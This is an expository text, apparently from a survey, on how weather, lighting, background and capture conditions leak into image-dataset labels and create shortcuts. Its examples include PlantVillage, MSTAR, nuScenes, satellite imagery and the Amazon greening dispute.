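The table shows two invented datasets, the woodland photos from the previous section and 10,000 street photos in which the object is a pedestrian.

| Photos | With the object | Without it | Share with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodland, cloudy | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| Woodland, sunny | 25 | 475 | 5% |
| Street, day | 3,600 | 5,400 | 40% |
| Street, night | 50 | 950 | 5% |

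If the condition were unrelated to the label, the last column would be the same in both rows of a dataset. Instead, it falls from 95 to 5 percent in the woodland photos and from 40 to 5 percent in the street photos. The small cells also matter, because they hold the exceptions from which a model could learn that the condition is unreliable. Only 50 photos here show pedestrians at night.

Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing the condition reduces uncertainty about the label. It is *I*(*Y*; *C*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*), where *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the label, −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*), and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the label's average entropy within each condition. It is zero if label and condition are independent, and it can't exceed *H*(*Y*). In the woodland photos the label has an entropy of 1 bit, and 0.29 bits remain once the sky is known, so the mutual information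 is 0.71 bits. In the street photos the label has an entropy of 0.95 bits, and the mutual information is only 0.04 bits.

The best condition-only baseline for such a table predicts the more common label in each row. It is right for 95 percent of the woodland photos, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For the street photos, it predicts "no pedestrian" both by day and by night and scores 63.5 percent, the same as it would score without the time of day. The street photos still have a leak, which this accuracy does not show. The rule "nobody is there at night" is right for 95 percent of the night photos, and a model that learned it would be dangerous.

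Averaging the accuracy over the two labels partly solves this. A baseline that answers "pedestrian" by day and "no pedestrian" by night scores 56.8 percent on that measure, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But this gain and the mutual information are both small because only a tenth of the photos were taken at night. Single numbers are useful for sorting through dozens of conditions quickly, but assessing a rare condition requires reading its row.

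Mutual information also comes out above zero by chance, especially when there are many categories. With 38 labels, 100 capture dates and 20,000 images, chance alone would produce roughly 0.13 bits. Shuffling the labels and recomputing estimates the chance level for a particular dataset.

Cross-tabulation works only for recorded conditions. A condition-only baseline doesn't need a record if its input is pixels that don't show the object. Anything in those pixels that predicts the label must come from the surroundings or from how the picture was taken. Researchers found two well-documented leaks this way.

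### Eight pixels from PlantVillage

PlantVillage is a popular dataset for training models to recognize plant diseases. Each of its 54,305 photos shows a single leaf and has one of 38 labels, which name a crop and either a disease or "healthy". Its creators picked the leaves, placed them against a gray or black background and photographed them outdoors with one camera, on sunny or cloudy days. Most papers that use it report accuracies above 98 percent.

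Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, reduced each photo to eight background pixels, one from each corner and one from the middle of each side. A random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) trained on these pixels alone predicted the labels of held-out photos with 49.0 percent accuracy, compared with 2.6 percent for guessing at random among the 38 labels. As a control, Noyan repeated the procedure with handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds, and the accuracy was 11.7 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing.

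The 2.6 percent baseline is somewhat too low because some labels are much more common than others. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei, 2026) reports 3,209 photos of tomato yellow leaf curl virus in the part of the dataset it used. Always giving that answer would score at least 6 percent on the whole dataset, which is still far below the 49 percent that Noyan's classifier scored using less than 0.1 percent of the background.

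A plain backdrop has no natural connection with a leaf disease, so Noyan attributes the leak to the way people took the photos, including the camera, their habits and the light. Weather could plausibly have contributed, because the color of the backdrop would differ if the photographers shot one disease on a cloudy day and another in sunshine. But it would also differ if they changed the backdrop or the exposure, and Noyan's test can't separate these explanations.

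Cutting out the background would not remove a lighting cue, since the same light falls on the leaf. Noyan tried to demonstrate this with blur, which also depends on how someone took the photo. A classifier given only a single number for the image's blurriness scored 11.7 percent on whole photos, 10.0 percent on leaves alone and 10.8 percent on backgrounds alone. The argument is right in principle, but these scores support it only weakly, because always guessing one common label would score at least half as high.

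Adding more photos to a dataset can create a new shortcut. Noyan examined an extended version of PlantVillage with 58 labels, of which 18 had only field photos and 28 had only laboratory photos. A model could rule out many labels just by recognizing the setting. A table of labels by setting would reveal the problem, because 46 of its 116 cells would be empty.

### Ground clutter in MSTAR

US defense agencies released MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, in the late 1990s. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radio echoes and works at night and through cloud. They include *clutter*, the echoes from the ground around the vehicle. In the standard test, networks train on images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal, then identify vehicles in images taken from 15 degrees with about 99 percent accuracy.

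Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, leaving a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the missing vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Blanking out a smaller square of 64 by 64 pixels raised accuracy only to 74.9 percent, so the information is spread through the clutter and not just next to the vehicle.

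Shaya credits Schumacher and Rosenbach with showing in 2004 that several radar methods scored well by exploiting clutter that was identical in the training and test images. The 2020 survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* lists this problem among the dataset's deficiencies. It adds that comparisons between published methods are unfair when some crop away more of the background than others.

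A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, and its creators contrasted this variety with MSTAR's single grass field. Shaya found that a network could still identify the vehicle from the background 63.3 percent of the time, against 2.5 percent for guessing. Since these vehicles aren't always centered, the position of the blank square could have helped identify some of them. But a network that received only that position scored 5.2 percent, so position explains little of the result. The standard random split may explain more. Shaya notes that images of a vehicle from neighboring directions are near-duplicates. The network may often have been recognizing a patch of ground it had already seen.

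PlantVillage and MSTAR therefore have proven label leaks through background and capture session, but no proven leak through weather. Clouds and darkness can't explain the MSTAR result, since the radar doesn't depend on daylight or a clear sky. Damp soil reflects radar differently from dry soil, so the weather could have contributed indirectly, but the collection details that might settle this are not public.

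### Night and country in nuScenes

nuScenes is a large driving dataset in which cars recorded 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, report that 55 percent of the labeled frames are from Boston and the rest from three districts of Singapore. Night accounts for 11.6 percent of the frames and rain for 19.4 percent. The team defined rain by drops on the windshield, which is worth knowing before using the label as a measure of weather.

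These percentages describe one condition at a time, so they can't show whether the conditions occur together. *DualCross* (Man, Gui and Wang, 2023) reports that all the Boston data are from daytime. It counts 467 of the 850 publicly labeled scenes in Boston and 383 in Singapore, and 99 of the 850 are at night. *PreSight* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2024) also counts 99 night scenes, 32 of them in Singapore's Holland Village. The counts and the statement about Boston together give the full table of city by time of day.

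| Scenes | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 467 | 0 |
| Singapore | 284 | 99 |

Every night scene is from Singapore, where traffic keeps left and the vegetation, buildings and road markings differ from Boston's. A baseline that used only darkness, predicting "Singapore" for night scenes and "Boston" for day scenes, would be right every time at night and 62 percent of the time by day. Its overall accuracy would be 67 percent, compared with 55 percent for always predicting "Boston".

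A network trained on nuScenes to predict where oncoming cars will appear could learn that they are always on the right at night. Testing on nuScenes would not reveal this mistake because the dataset has no night scenes from Boston. The same gap affects any comparison of detectors' day and night performance across the whole dataset, since the mix of countries changes with the light. Comparing only the day and night scenes from Singapore avoids this problem.

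Man and colleagues had a related problem when they adapted a model from Boston to Singapore using unlabeled Singapore images. A standard adaptation method lowered the model's score for locating vehicles from 17.6 to 13.0 out of 100, which they attributed to the mix of day and night scenes in Singapore. When they adapted the model in two stages, starting with the change of city, the score rose to 18.8.

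Even the 99 night scenes vary less than 99 separately recorded scenes would. Caesar and colleagues cut their 1,000 scenes from 84 drives, about 12 per drive, so at that rate the night scenes come from about eight drives. Scenes from one drive share their weather, their streets and often the same parked cars. *xMUDA* (2019), which used nuScenes to adapt models from day to night, had to merge the object types into five broad categories because some splits, such as the night split, had so few labeled objects. Yuan and colleagues point out that the official training and validation scenes also overlap geographically, so a model can score well partly by remembering particular streets.

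An experiment by Shaya suggests how an empty cell, meaning a label with no images under some condition, can hurt a model. The capture condition was the radar's downward viewing angle. Networks trained only on images from 15 degrees identified vehicles from 60 degrees with 22.4 percent accuracy. In another version, 30 of the 40 vehicle types also had training images from 60 degrees, with the total number of images per type unchanged. Accuracy on the other ten types fell to 9.0 percent, and the networks mistook 89.5 percent of those types' test images for one of the 30. They had apparently learned that an image from 60 degrees must show a vehicle type they had already seen from that angle. By analogy, training a model on night images of cars but not of cyclists could make it worse at recognizing cyclists at night than training it on no night images at all, though the experiment did not test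 this.

A condition that never varies within a dataset has zero mutual information with every label, so it can't become a shortcut there. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023) compares six driving datasets. Three of them, KITTI, Tsinghua-Daimler and CityPersons, contain only dry daytime scenes. Models trained on these may do badly at night because darkness is unfamiliar. But if a developer tries to fix this by adding night images from another city, darkness will indicate the city, as it does in nuScenes. The comparison also lists snow in nuImages, a companion dataset to nuScenes from Boston and Singapore. The snow images must be from Boston, since it doesn't snow in Singapore.

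### Differences that nobody thought to label

If a dataset has no column for weather, a developer can't cross-tabulate weather with the labels. An alternative is *set difference captioning*, in which a program receives two sets of images and describes what is more common in the first. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called VisDiff. It takes 20 random images from each set, captions each one, and has the language model GPT-4 suggest differences between the two lists of captions. After several rounds with new samples, CLIP scores how well each suggestion matches every image in both sets. VisDiff then ranks the suggestions by the probability that a random image from the first set matches better than a random image from the second. A probability of 0.5 means the suggestion doesn't separate the sets.

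Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences, some of them in weather or time of day. GPT-4 graded its answers, giving half marks for a partial match. On the 50 hardest pairs, such as people doing yoga versus people meditating in the mountains, VisDiff's top suggestion scored 61 percent on average and the best of its top five scored 80 percent. On the 50 easiest pairs, those scores were 88 and 99 percent.

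In those sets, nearly all the images showed the difference, but in real datasets a difference often appears in only a small share of the images. In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026), Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues built a benchmark, AD-Diff Bench, to test this on traffic images. They compared cropped pictures of individual road users, because descriptions of whole street scenes tend to miss details. On pairs of image sets sorted by human annotations from driving datasets, their version of VisDiff scored 60 percent for its top suggestion and 83 percent for the best of five.

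They then diluted both sets with images that didn't show the difference. The scores held steady until these made up about half the images, then fell rapidly, and no method was reliable when the difference was very rare. Truetsch and colleagues give ambulances as an example of a rare but important object. In nuImages, 42 of 784,444 labeled vehicles are ambulances.

Both steps of the method have trouble with rare differences. The program drew 20 images from each set in each of three rounds, or 60 from each set in total. If the relevant feature is in 1 percent of the images, the chance of drawing it at least once is 45 percent. For ambulances it is 0.3 percent, and the program is unlikely to suggest a difference that doesn't appear in its samples. The ranking step also gives rare differences low scores. If a feature is present in a fraction *c* of the first set and absent from the second, even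 a perfect matcher gives it a score of only 0.5 + *c*/2. Night scenes make up 26 percent of the labeled Singapore scenes in nuScenes and none of the Boston ones, which gives a score of 0.63. Darkness is easy to see, so a program might well find it, but 26 percent is in the range where the benchmark scores were falling.

Truetsch and colleagues also ran their method on pedestrians from two districts, Queenstown in Singapore and Seaport in Boston. The method's top eight suggestions included work vests, construction zones and T-shirts. The researchers could support all eight with annotations or public statistics. A developer might not have thought to check whether pedestrians in one city were more often construction workers.

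These programs can also report differences that don't exist. When the researchers completely shuffled two sets together, making them statistically identical, a simpler method without the ranking step still produced the original description 35 percent of the time. A suggestion from such a tool is best treated as a new column for the cross-tabulation and counted in a fresh sample of images. When the two sets are the images with and without tanks, the top suggestion will probably be "tanks". Blanking out the objects first, as Shaya did with the radar images, should make the weather easier to find.

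### Traces of the camera

Some capture conditions leave traces that people can't see. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier on the numbers to predict how each image was taken or processed. With CLIP-type encoders, such classifiers could identify which of six JPEG compression levels had been used with more than 80 percent accuracy, compared with 17 percent for guessing.

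Camera settings were harder to study because they vary with the subject. A photographer might use a long lens mainly for birds. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95 percent of each photo, which left too little to recognize the subject. The classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20 percent of the time with every CLIP-type encoder, and more than 30 percent with some. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11 percent of the time. The encoders also retained traces of exposure time and ISO, the sensor's sensitivity to light. Cameras usually raise both in the dark, so these traces partly reflect the lighting.

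The traces mattered only when they were correlated with the labels. In one test, the researchers classified each photo by finding the most similar photos in a labeled collection. Assigning compression levels at random barely affected accuracy. But when photos with the correct label had a different compression level from the test photo, and all the others shared its level, accuracy fell sharply for some encoders. CLIP-type models were the most affected. Models trained without captions on heavily altered copies of images were the least affected. Ramos and colleagues found that adding such alterations to the training of a CLIP-type model reduced the traces.

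They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice under the same conditions, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder had to find the matching photo from the other camera. Some encoders were almost always right when the wrong answers also came from the other camera, but their accuracy fell below 85 percent when the wrong answers came from the same camera as the original. A photo of a different object taken with the same camera could score as more similar than a photo of the same object taken with the other camera.

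An audit should therefore cross-tabulate the labels with camera model, exposure, ISO and compression level as well as weather. Image files often record these settings. Developers who build on CLIP have another reason to check them, because its encoder has already extracted information about them that a simple classifier can use directly.

### Whether a model uses what the audit finds

An audit can show that a shortcut is available, but not whether a model uses it. The networks that scored 73.3 percent on MSTAR's clutter were trained on the clutter alone. Shaya also trained networks on only the central 64-by-64 square, and they scored 98.5 percent, so a network trained on whole images could in principle ignore most of the clutter. Shaya's result for SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, has the same limitation. With the vehicles blanked out, SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points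 higher than a network pretrained on ordinary photos. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, but the experiment shows only that it can extract more from the background when the vehicles are missing.

Tests suggest that networks trained on whole images use the clutter. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) measured the clutter's contribution with Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the parts of an image by averaging the effect of adding each part to different combinations of the others. Clutter received some of the credit. Randomly varying its strength relative to the vehicle reduced the clutter's share, but large models still overfitted to its texture.

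Shaya found evidence of harm by training networks on ATRNet-STAR's two simplest scenes and testing them in three others. With whole images, accuracy was 96.8 percent in the training scenes and 22.8 percent in the new ones. Networks that saw only a square around the vehicle scored 94.7 percent in the training scenes and 30.8 percent in the new ones. The background outside the square had therefore been misleading, but most of the loss remained without it. Clutter inside the square may explain some of the remaining loss, because the square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle only about 45.

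The plant-disease network of Molhi and colleagues seems to have made little use of the background. They trained it on equal numbers of original photos, leaves cut out of their backgrounds, and leaves on random backgrounds. It scored 98.97 percent on original test photos and 96.62 percent on leaves alone. When they removed the leaf and kept the background, accuracy fell to 23.58 percent. Always guessing the most common of the 15 labels would score 15.5 percent. Some of the difference may come from their method of removing leaves by color, which sometimes left the leaf's outline visible. They didn't report the same test for the network before this training, so it is unclear whether the training removed a reliance on the background or the network never had one.

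## Season, sun angle and haze in satellite and aerial images

Satellite images of the same place in June and December can look very different even if nothing on the ground has moved. The sun is at a different height, the trees may have lost their leaves, and there may be snow or haze. These changes partly follow the calendar, so a model could use them as shortcuts for detecting seasonal events such as floods and stubble burning.

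### How light enters the image

The height of the sun determines the length of shadows. On flat ground, an object of height *h* casts a shadow of length *h* / tan *e*, where *e* is the sun's elevation, its angle above the horizon. The elevation depends on the latitude *φ*, the date and the time of day:

sin *e* = sin *φ* sin *δ* + cos *φ* cos *δ* cos *H*

Here *δ* is the latitude at which the noon sun is directly overhead on that date. It moves between 23.4° north in June and 23.4° south in December. *H* is the time before or after solar noon, converted to an angle at 15° per hour.

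For satellites with a fixed overpass time, such as NASA's Terra, *H* barely changes, and *Online deforestation detection* (2017) found a clear yearly cycle in the sun's angle. The table applies the formula to Terra's overpass time, about 10:30 in the morning.

| Latitude | Sun elevation, June | Shadow of a 10 m object, June | Sun elevation, December | Shadow of a 10 m object, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
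| 5° south (Amazonia) | 54° | 7 m | 62° | 5 m |
| 34° north (Atlanta) | 68° | 4 m | 29° | 18 m |
| 50° north | 58° | 6 m | 14° | 40 m |

At 50° north, a network could easily tell June from December by the length of the shadows. Shadows change less with the season near the equator, but the change was enough to start a long debate about whether the dry-season greening seen in satellite images of the Amazon was real.

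A camera pointed straight down captures roofs and treetops, while a tilted camera also captures walls and the sides of trees. When the sun is behind the camera, objects hide most of their shadows, so a forest looks brighter than when the camera faces the sun. Haze adds light that never reached the ground, which brightens dark surfaces and lowers contrast. Thick haze also hides the ground, so it can degrade an image while giving the model a clue about when the satellite took it.

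Developers often discard poorly lit images, and this can link season to place. *Very high resolution canopy height maps from RGB imagery* (2023) describes a model that estimates tree height, trained on a satellite mosaic with less than 2 percent cloud cover and the sun less than 60° from the vertical. By the formula above, this rule excludes midwinter images north of about 37°, even at noon. At 50° north it excludes everything from late October to late February, so snowy and leafless forests will be rarer in the images than on the ground.

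*Mapping smallholder cashew plantations to inform sustainable tree crop expansion in Benin* (2023) similarly limited its images to November through May because the other months are too cloudy. Filters like these would tie the season to a label if most examples with that label came from one region, such as the far north.

### The dispute over Amazon greening

By the mid-2000s, satellite data and ground measurements suggested that many Amazon forests become greener in the dry season. Because the dry season is sunnier, the finding implied that light limits these forests more than water does, which matters for predicting how they will respond to drought. In 2014, a team led by Douglas Morton argued in *Nature* that the satellites had detected a change in the light rather than in the leaves. The dispute shows how hard it can be to separate the light from the object, even for specialists who know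 which confounder to look for, but it is not evidence of a learned shortcut because nobody involved trained an image classifier.

Most of the satellite evidence came from MODIS, an instrument on Terra and its sister satellite Aqua, and from a number that researchers calculate from its measurements, the enhanced vegetation index:

EVI = 2.5 (*N* − *R*) / (*N* + 6*R* − 7.5*B* + 1)

*N*, *R* and *B* are the fractions of near-infrared, red and blue light that the surface reflects. Leaves reflect a lot of near-infrared light and absorb red light, so new leaves can raise the index. Less shade also raises it. Goncalves explains in a dissertation on the central Amazon that as the dry season goes on, the sun is higher when the satellite passes over, so each pixel contains less shade and the forest reflects more near-infrared light.

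An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how large this effect can be. If *N* is 0.30, *R* is 0.02 and *B* is 0.01, the EVI is 0.52. If the shade shrinks and all three values rise by 20 percent, the EVI becomes 0.59, although the leaves are the same. An older index, NDVI, is (*N* − *R*) / (*N* + *R*), so the increase cancels out and the index stays at 0.875.

Morton's team corrected for this by recalculating the reflectance as if the sun and the sensor had always been in the same positions. This reduced the seasonal rise in EVI by 77 percent, from 0.071 to 0.016, according to *Morton et al. reply* (2016). Measurements from a satellite lidar, which provides its own light instead of relying on the sun, also showed no large change in the amount of leaves. Simulations of light in a forest whose leaves never changed gave results consistent with both.

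Saleska, Wu and colleagues replied in *Dry-season greening of Amazon forests* (2016) that the remaining rise was still statistically significant. They had already set out their wider case in a conference abstract, *For everything there is a season, including Amazonian tropical forests* (2014). Instruments on four towers across the equatorial Amazon showed that the forest's capacity for photosynthesis rises in the dry season, independently of seasonal changes in the climate. Cameras on two of the towers showed that trees put out new leaves mainly in the dry season.

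Morton answered that the corrected NDVI fell slightly while the EVI rose. No leaf change that accompanies higher forest productivity would push the two indices in opposite directions, so the small remaining changes probably came from an imperfect correction. He also objected that one of his opponents' graphs treated partly corrected data as fully corrected. As for the towers, a different sun angle changes how light spreads among the leaves, which could increase photosynthesis without any net change in the leaves.

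That last argument weakens the tower measurements as evidence of greening, but it doesn't explain the camera images, which showed the new leaves directly, though at only two sites. Comparing October with March needs little correction for sun angle, because in central Amazonia the sun is between 20° and 30° from the vertical at the satellite overpass in both months. Satellites recorded less near-infrared light in March from every viewing direction, which the sun's height can't easily explain. This supports a real difference between the end of the dry season and the middle of the wet season, though the dispute was mainly about changes within the dry season, when the sun's height does vary.

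Later work suggests why the two sides disagreed. NGEE-Tropics' *Biological processes dominate seasonality of remotely sensed canopy greenness* (2017) summarizes a study of one site, Tapajós, that put field measurements of leaves into a simulation of light in the canopy. The simulation explained about 70 percent of the variation in the vegetation index. Changes in leaf age accounted for 66 percent of the simulated seasonal pattern, leafless crowns for 33 percent, and total leaf area for only 1 percent. Morton's team could therefore have been right that the amount of leaves hardly changed, while the forest still became greener as new leaves replaced old ones. An earlier study cited by Doughty (2020) found that the faint glow plants emit after absorbing light also increased in the dry season, and that changes in sun angle, cloud cover or incoming sunlight could not explain the increase on their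 own.

Clouds were another possible source of error. Hashimoto, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *New generation geostationary satellite observations support seasonality in greenness of the Amazon*, used a satellite that stays above the same point on the equator and takes an image every 10 to 15 minutes. Between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., it averaged 23.6 clear views of each place in February 2018 and 58.7 in September. At Terra's overpass time alone, the averages were 1.0 and 2.5. With so few clear views, leftover cloud in the wet season can lower the index and make the dry season look greener by comparison.

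Hashimoto and colleagues found a seasonal change in NDVI in 85 percent of the evergreen forest, about three times the area in an earlier MODIS study. They used NDVI partly because it depends much less than EVI on the positions of the sun and the sensor. For each pixel, they compared the three consecutive months with the highest average against the three with the lowest. Because they picked these months after seeing the data, random variation would pass their significance test more often than the nominal 5 percent. But they ignored differences below 0.022, the largest change they expected from smoke, and the map for 2019 had a similar pattern. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result.

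The timing varied by region. At Reserva Jaru, in the southern Amazon, NDVI was about 0.74 from August to November and 0.78 in the other months, so that forest looked less green late in the dry season. NASA reported more simply that forests were on average 10 to 15 percent greener in the dry season. Near Manaus, data from the new satellite showed no seasonal change, although ground measurements showed that leaf area rose from 5.5 square meters per square meter of ground in July and August to 6.5 in November and December. In such dense forest, the index hardly responds to additional leaves.

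On balance, Morton's team was right that most of the rise in EVI came from changing light, but the forests do change with the seasons, and at some sites new leaves appear in the dry months. Correcting for sun angle did not settle this. The most convincing evidence came from instruments that viewed the forest at different angles and times from the satellite, such as the tower cameras.

### False changes between images

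Change detection compares two images of a place to find what changed on the ground. Differences in sunlight can produce false changes. By the formula above, a 10-meter building in Atlanta casts a 4-meter shadow in June and an 18-meter one in December. In images with half-meter pixels, a strip of ground about 28 pixels long turns dark between the two dates, and a program that only subtracts one image from the other will mark it as a change. Snow and fallen leaves can cause false changes over whole landscapes.

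In change detection, a seasonal difference between two images of the same place can become a shortcut when it affects some labels more than others. For example, if the two images in each training pair came from different seasons when there were new buildings and from the same season when there were none, a network could predict "change" whenever the shadows differed in length. Choosing both images from the same week of different years keeps the sun at nearly the same height, but an early spring or a late snowfall can still change the scene.

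Haze can also make land appear to change when it has not. In 2007, Saleska and colleagues reported that the Amazon had become greener during the 2005 drought. *Amazon forests did not green-up during the 2005 drought* (2010) could not reproduce this result with either the old or the improved satellite data, and attributed the earlier finding to measurements corrupted by the atmosphere.

A change in the number of images taken each year can look like a change in vegetation. Researchers often track vegetation by the highest NDVI in each year, since cloud and haze usually lower the index. But the highest of many values tends to be higher than the highest of a few. If measurements vary randomly around an average with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of three will be about 0.04 above the average, and the highest of ten about 0.08 above it. An archive that grew from three clear images a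 summer to ten would therefore show greening even if the vegetation had not changed.

Bayle, Gascoin and colleagues (2024) found this problem in Landsat images, which have become more frequent over the decades (*Landsat-based greening trends in alpine ecosystems are inflated by multidecadal increases*). The bias was worst where the snow melts late and the growing season is short, because a few images can easily miss the greenest days. Hashimoto and colleagues also used the highest NDVI in each period and had more clear views in the dry season, so the same effect could have exaggerated the greening in that season. It can't explain the result at Reserva Jaru, where the index was lowest late in the dry season.

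These false changes are measurement errors that would occur without any machine learning. They matter for trained models because researchers may use such indices as labels, or train networks on the images used to compute them. If the test set has the same errors, a model would then score higher by reproducing them.

### Functional Map of the World

There is little direct evidence that a trained model used light or weather as a shortcut in overhead images. The closest comes from *Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017), which describes a dataset of the same name containing more than a million satellite images from 207 countries and territories. Models had to assign each marked area to one of 62 categories, such as "airport" or "flooded road", or reject it as a false detection. Each image came with metadata, including the date and time, the approximate location,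 the viewing angle, and the sun's elevation and compass direction.

The metadata could legitimately help a model interpret an image. If the sun's elevation is *e*, an object's height is the length of its shadow multiplied by tan *e*, so knowing *e* could help a model tell a tower from a low building. The time of day could also help, because an office's parking lot is full during business hours and an apartment block's is not. But the metadata could also reveal the label because of how the researchers collected the images. To measure this, they trained one model on the metadata alone, a condition-only baseline like the networks that identified MSTAR's vehicles using only ground clutter.

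The table shows F1 scores for some of the categories. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Category | Metadata only | Images only | Images and metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | 0.625 | 0.296 | 0.638 |
| Impoverished settlement | 0.538 | 0.410 | 0.750 |
| Debris or rubble | 0.381 | 0.403 | 0.474 |
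| Crop field | 0.514 | 0.888 | 0.930 |
| Electric substation | 0.000 | 0.849 | 0.858 |

The metadata-only model scored an average of 0.193 across the 62 categories, compared with 0.679 for the image network. For flooded roads, however, it did more than twice as well as the image network. Christie and colleagues had trouble finding examples of this category, and they reused data from humanitarian campaigns for the hardest ones. They acknowledge that the flooded-road examples are geographically biased. Many of them probably came from a few floods, so the place and date would often be enough to identify a flooded road.

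Adding the metadata to the image network more than doubled its score for flooded roads, so the combined model evidently used the metadata. If the correlation between the metadata and flooding came from a few past floods, the metadata would be a shortcut and would not help with the next flood. The model probably relied more on place and date than on light. It received the sun's angles as numbers, but Christie and colleagues didn't test them separately, and they follow almost entirely from the place, date and time, which the model also received. The image network's low score suggests that it could not recover most of this information from shadows or haze.

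To deal with this bias, the researchers included the false detections. An image could contain both a real flooded road and a marked area that was something else, with nearly the same metadata, so a model had to use the pixels to tell them apart. The researchers also repeated the test without the cases that the metadata-only model had got right. On the remaining cases, adding metadata raised the image network's average only from 0.685 to 0.695, compared with a rise from 0.678 to 0.722 on all the cases. About three-quarters of the gain disappeared, though Christie and colleagues conclude that metadata helps beyond exploiting bias, and they may be right. The test somewhat understates the value of metadata, because it removes the cases where metadata was useful for good reasons along with those where it revealed the label by accident.

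The researchers deliberately gave the ordinary test set a similar mix of locations and viewing angles to the training set, so it could not have exposed the problem. WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, includes a version of the dataset that divides the images by year and region. A model that had memorized the dates of particular floods would score lower on this harder test. But a lower score in later years or in another region could also reflect new buildings, other construction styles or different satellites. A split by year would also leave most sun-angle shortcuts in place, because the sun returns to the same height on the same date every year.

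### Atlanta from 27 angles

Researchers can use another dataset, *SpaceNet MVOI* (Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2019), to study viewing angle without any link to the label. On December 22, 2009, a satellite took 27 images of the same 665 square kilometers around Atlanta in a single pass of about five minutes, so the sun hardly moved. Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues outlined 126,747 buildings in the image closest to vertical and used the same outlines for all 27 images, so a model can't use the angle to predict where the buildings are.

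Models had to outline the buildings, and an outline counted as correct if it overlapped the true one enough. The table shows the F1 scores of TernausNet, the best model, by the angles of its training and test images, measured from the vertical.

| Test images | Trained on all angles | Trained on up to 25° | Trained on 25–40° | Trained on 40° or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25° | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
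| 25–40° | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 40° or more | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The scores in the table can be used to separate degradation from unfamiliarity. A model trained and tested on nearly vertical views scored 0.59, while one trained and tested on the most slanted views scored only 0.27. This 0.32 gap is mostly due to the difficulty of the images, since tall buildings hide others and roofs appear shifted from the ground outlines that the model has to predict. The model trained on nearly vertical views scored 0.04 on the most slanted ones. The further loss of 0.23 is due to unfamiliarity, because training on slanted views would have prevented it.

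Slanted images also have lower resolution, but that was not the main problem. When the researchers reduced all the images to the resolution of the most slanted view, TernausNet's average score fell only from 0.43 to 0.41.

Models trained only on north-facing views did particularly badly on south-facing views, and lighting may be part of the reason. In late December the sun is low in Atlanta's southern sky, so north-facing views show sunlit walls and south-facing views show shaded ones. Weir and colleagues suggest that the different lighting and shadows made some directions harder, but they didn't test this, and they note that the smaller training set may have contributed. Geometry is another possible explanation. A roof appears shifted in the direction the camera is facing, so a model that had learned to correct for the shift in north-facing views would make it worse in south-facing ones.

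If the lighting caused the failure, it did so by degrading the images, by being unfamiliar to the model, or both. Randomly brightening and darkening the training images by up to 50 percent did not prevent the failure, which is unsurprising because changing the brightness doesn't move any shadows. One dataset from a single December morning also can't be used to study haze or summer light. Weir and colleagues say it is impossible to build a dataset from existing images that covers every angle, season, place, sensor, and kind of weather and light.

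### Whether tighter labels help

People usually label objects in aerial images by drawing a rectangle around each one, which includes some background that a model might learn to rely on. Tracing the exact outline takes longer and costs more, but it lets a developer remove the background. *Impact of Label Types on Training SWIN Models with Overhead Imagery* (Ford, Hutchison and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the extra work is worthwhile, using a public collection of aerial and satellite images with 15 types of object, such as ships, storage tanks and small vehicles.

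They trained one classifier on the full rectangles and another on the objects alone, with everything outside the outline set to black. On new images with backgrounds, the first was right 88.2 percent of the time and the second 81.2 percent. Small vehicles make up about 74 percent of the labeled objects, so a model that always answered "small vehicle" would do fairly well. When the researchers kept only the eight most common types and balanced them for training, the scores were 64.3 and 49.7 percent.

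The second classifier had trouble because it had never seen a background. It apparently treated the background as part of the object, which might explain why it mistook so many things for storage tanks, which are large. When the researchers blacked out the background in the test images too, it scored 88.8 percent on all 15 types and 70.4 percent on the eight common ones, slightly better than the first classifier had done on full rectangles.

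This doesn't show whether the first classifier relied on the background, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. To measure that reliance, the researchers would have had to put the objects on backgrounds that usually accompany a different label. They did show that removing backgrounds from the training images is a poor remedy if the model will be used on images that have them.

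Labeling objects with outlines instead of rectangles made almost no difference to object detectors, which have to find objects in a larger image. A detector trained with outlines had a mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, of 0.239, compared with 0.236 for one trained with rectangles. Both detectors were trained on whole images, so the outlines marked where each object ended but did not prevent the detector from using the object's surroundings.

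### Robustness tests of newer models

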